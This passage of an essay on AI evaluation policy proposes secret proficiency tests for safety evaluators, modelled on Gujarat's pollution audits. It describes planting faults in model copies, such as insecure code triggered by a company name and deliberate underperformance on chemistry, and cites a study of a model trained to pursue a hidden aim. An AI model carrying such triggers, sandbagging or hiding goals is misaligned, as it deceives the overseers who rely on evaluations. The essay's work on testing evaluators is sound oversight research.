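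Gujarat's checkers could visit the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their reading with the auditor's. In AI evaluation there is often no such measurement to check against, so if two teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, a third team may only add another opinion.

One way round this is to create a case with a known answer. In a theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, David Rahman suggested that an employer could secretly change something a monitor is supposed to watch and see whether the monitor reports it. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI, modelled on proficiency tests in forensic laboratories. Accredited testers would give evaluators cases to examine and, where feasible, hide some of them in routine work.

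Secrecy matters because an open test mainly measures ability. Many of Gujarat's auditors could presumably have passed an exam in measuring pollution. They failed when a client was paying them and they thought nobody would check their work.

Even a skilled evaluator can use a method that doesn't measure the risk in question. A team might run a biology quiz on a model flawlessly, but the score may not predict whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of what each method can detect and under what conditions. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they compare a computer model's predictions with experimental data. Where no reliable method exists, evaluators would have to say so. This might apply to much of their work, since *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about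 the state of the science.

The oversight body would also review some finished evaluations, much as inspectors review company audits. It would choose some at random, some because the stakes were high and some because of credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new work while the body reviewed its status.

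### What a proficiency test could look like

Suppose a testing body makes 20 copies of a model whose weights are public and trains a fault into ten of them. One copy might write insecure code whenever a user mentions a certain company, and another might deliberately do badly on chemistry questions. The other ten get harmless extra training, so that signs of tampering don't reveal which copies are faulty.

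Each evaluator gets ten working days, 200,000 queries and $20,000 of computing power. It must say which copies are faulty and describe each fault, and it gets credit only if the description is right. Three evaluators might score as follows. The last two rows assume that a reader starts with a 30% chance that a model has a serious fault:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
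| Faults found, out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 10 sound copies | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 9% | 20% | 13% |
| Chance of a fault after a warning | 77% | 100% | 36% |

For evaluator A, the chance of a fault after a clean report is (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9%. Evaluator C found the most faults, but it raises so many false alarms that its warnings are very weak evidence of a fault. Evaluator B's warnings are the most credible, but it misses more than half of the faults.

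A training record would show none of this, since all three teams might have taken the same two-week course. In the Audit Cards example, the reader had to guess from a line about staff experience how often an evaluator would find a danger. A test like this would measure that rate. If enough evaluators took the test, their scores would also show which kinds of training help, and readers could then learn something from a line about training on an audit card.

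Twenty copies would still be too few for a precise score. An evaluator that found eight faults out of ten could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. If it found 40 out of 50, the range would narrow to about 66% to 90%. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Evaluators could learn to recognise the testers' habits, so the testers would need to keep inventing new faults. They would also need to use harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

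In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic successfully ran a small version of such a test. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Reports of an evaluator's score should therefore always state how much access the evaluator had.

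If an evaluator only sends queries, the developer could hide such a test in its routine work by putting a faulty copy of the model behind the usual interface. The developer would have to keep the test secret, though, and might be tempted to warn an evaluator it liked. A team that works inside the company and reads its logs would be almost impossible to fool, so a second team could repeat part of its work instead.

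### Money, people and control of the fund

Money is probably the smallest obstacle. If ten developers each had two $1 million audits a year, and other evaluators repeated a fifth of the work, the total cost would be about $24 million. Koivula and Tlaie's formula would raise at least $100 million from ten companies of the size they had in mind.

Qualified evaluators and checkers would be harder to find in AI. Random assignment does little if only two teams can do the job. Gujarat also had a separate group of qualified checkers, from engineering colleges that never competed with the auditors for the same plants. In AI, the people best able to check an evaluator's work often work for its rivals or partners. Universities and government institutes could fill some of this gap, but they would need more staff.

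Developers will also object to letting in evaluators they didn't choose, because each new team is another possible source of leaks. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body vet evaluators' security, restrict copying and punish leaks. These measures seem adequate for most work. But a developer may reasonably fear that a contractor who sees its most valuable secrets, such as a new training method, will remember them when working for a competitor the next month.

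Political control worries me less than industry control in the short run, but it would grow with the fund.

Whoever appoints the administrator could steer work towards friendly evaluators, or cut the budget after an embarrassing report. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms, published rules and some independence from government, but admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. Gujarat's software offers a simpler safeguard. A committee could decide which evaluators qualify for each specialty, and a lottery could then choose among them, leaving much less room for favouritism.

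### Letting public bodies do the sensitive tests

A government could avoid some of these problems by testing models itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to be more involved where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and the risks were uncertain or could badly harm outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do most of the auditing and public bodies oversee them.

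Stein and colleagues recommend a similar split for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals, while private firms could handle most black-box tests and audits of security and governance. Fewer private firms would then see developers' most sensitive secrets. But the study describes who audits each industry and doesn't measure the quality of the audits, so it is weak evidence that public testers would do better.

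They estimate that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. Two bodies of 200 would together need more people than the few hundred who worked full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models in early 2026. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a publicly funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pool as industry. That would help the government compete for experts but would not increase their number.

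Public testing can also be less open than private testing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the US government's framework for testing advanced models for not disclosing its criteria, the companies involved or the "trusted partners" who get early access. Some of this secrecy may protect national security, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the evaluators. A public body could keep its test questions secret and still take the same proficiency tests as private evaluators, with an outside tester publishing the scores.
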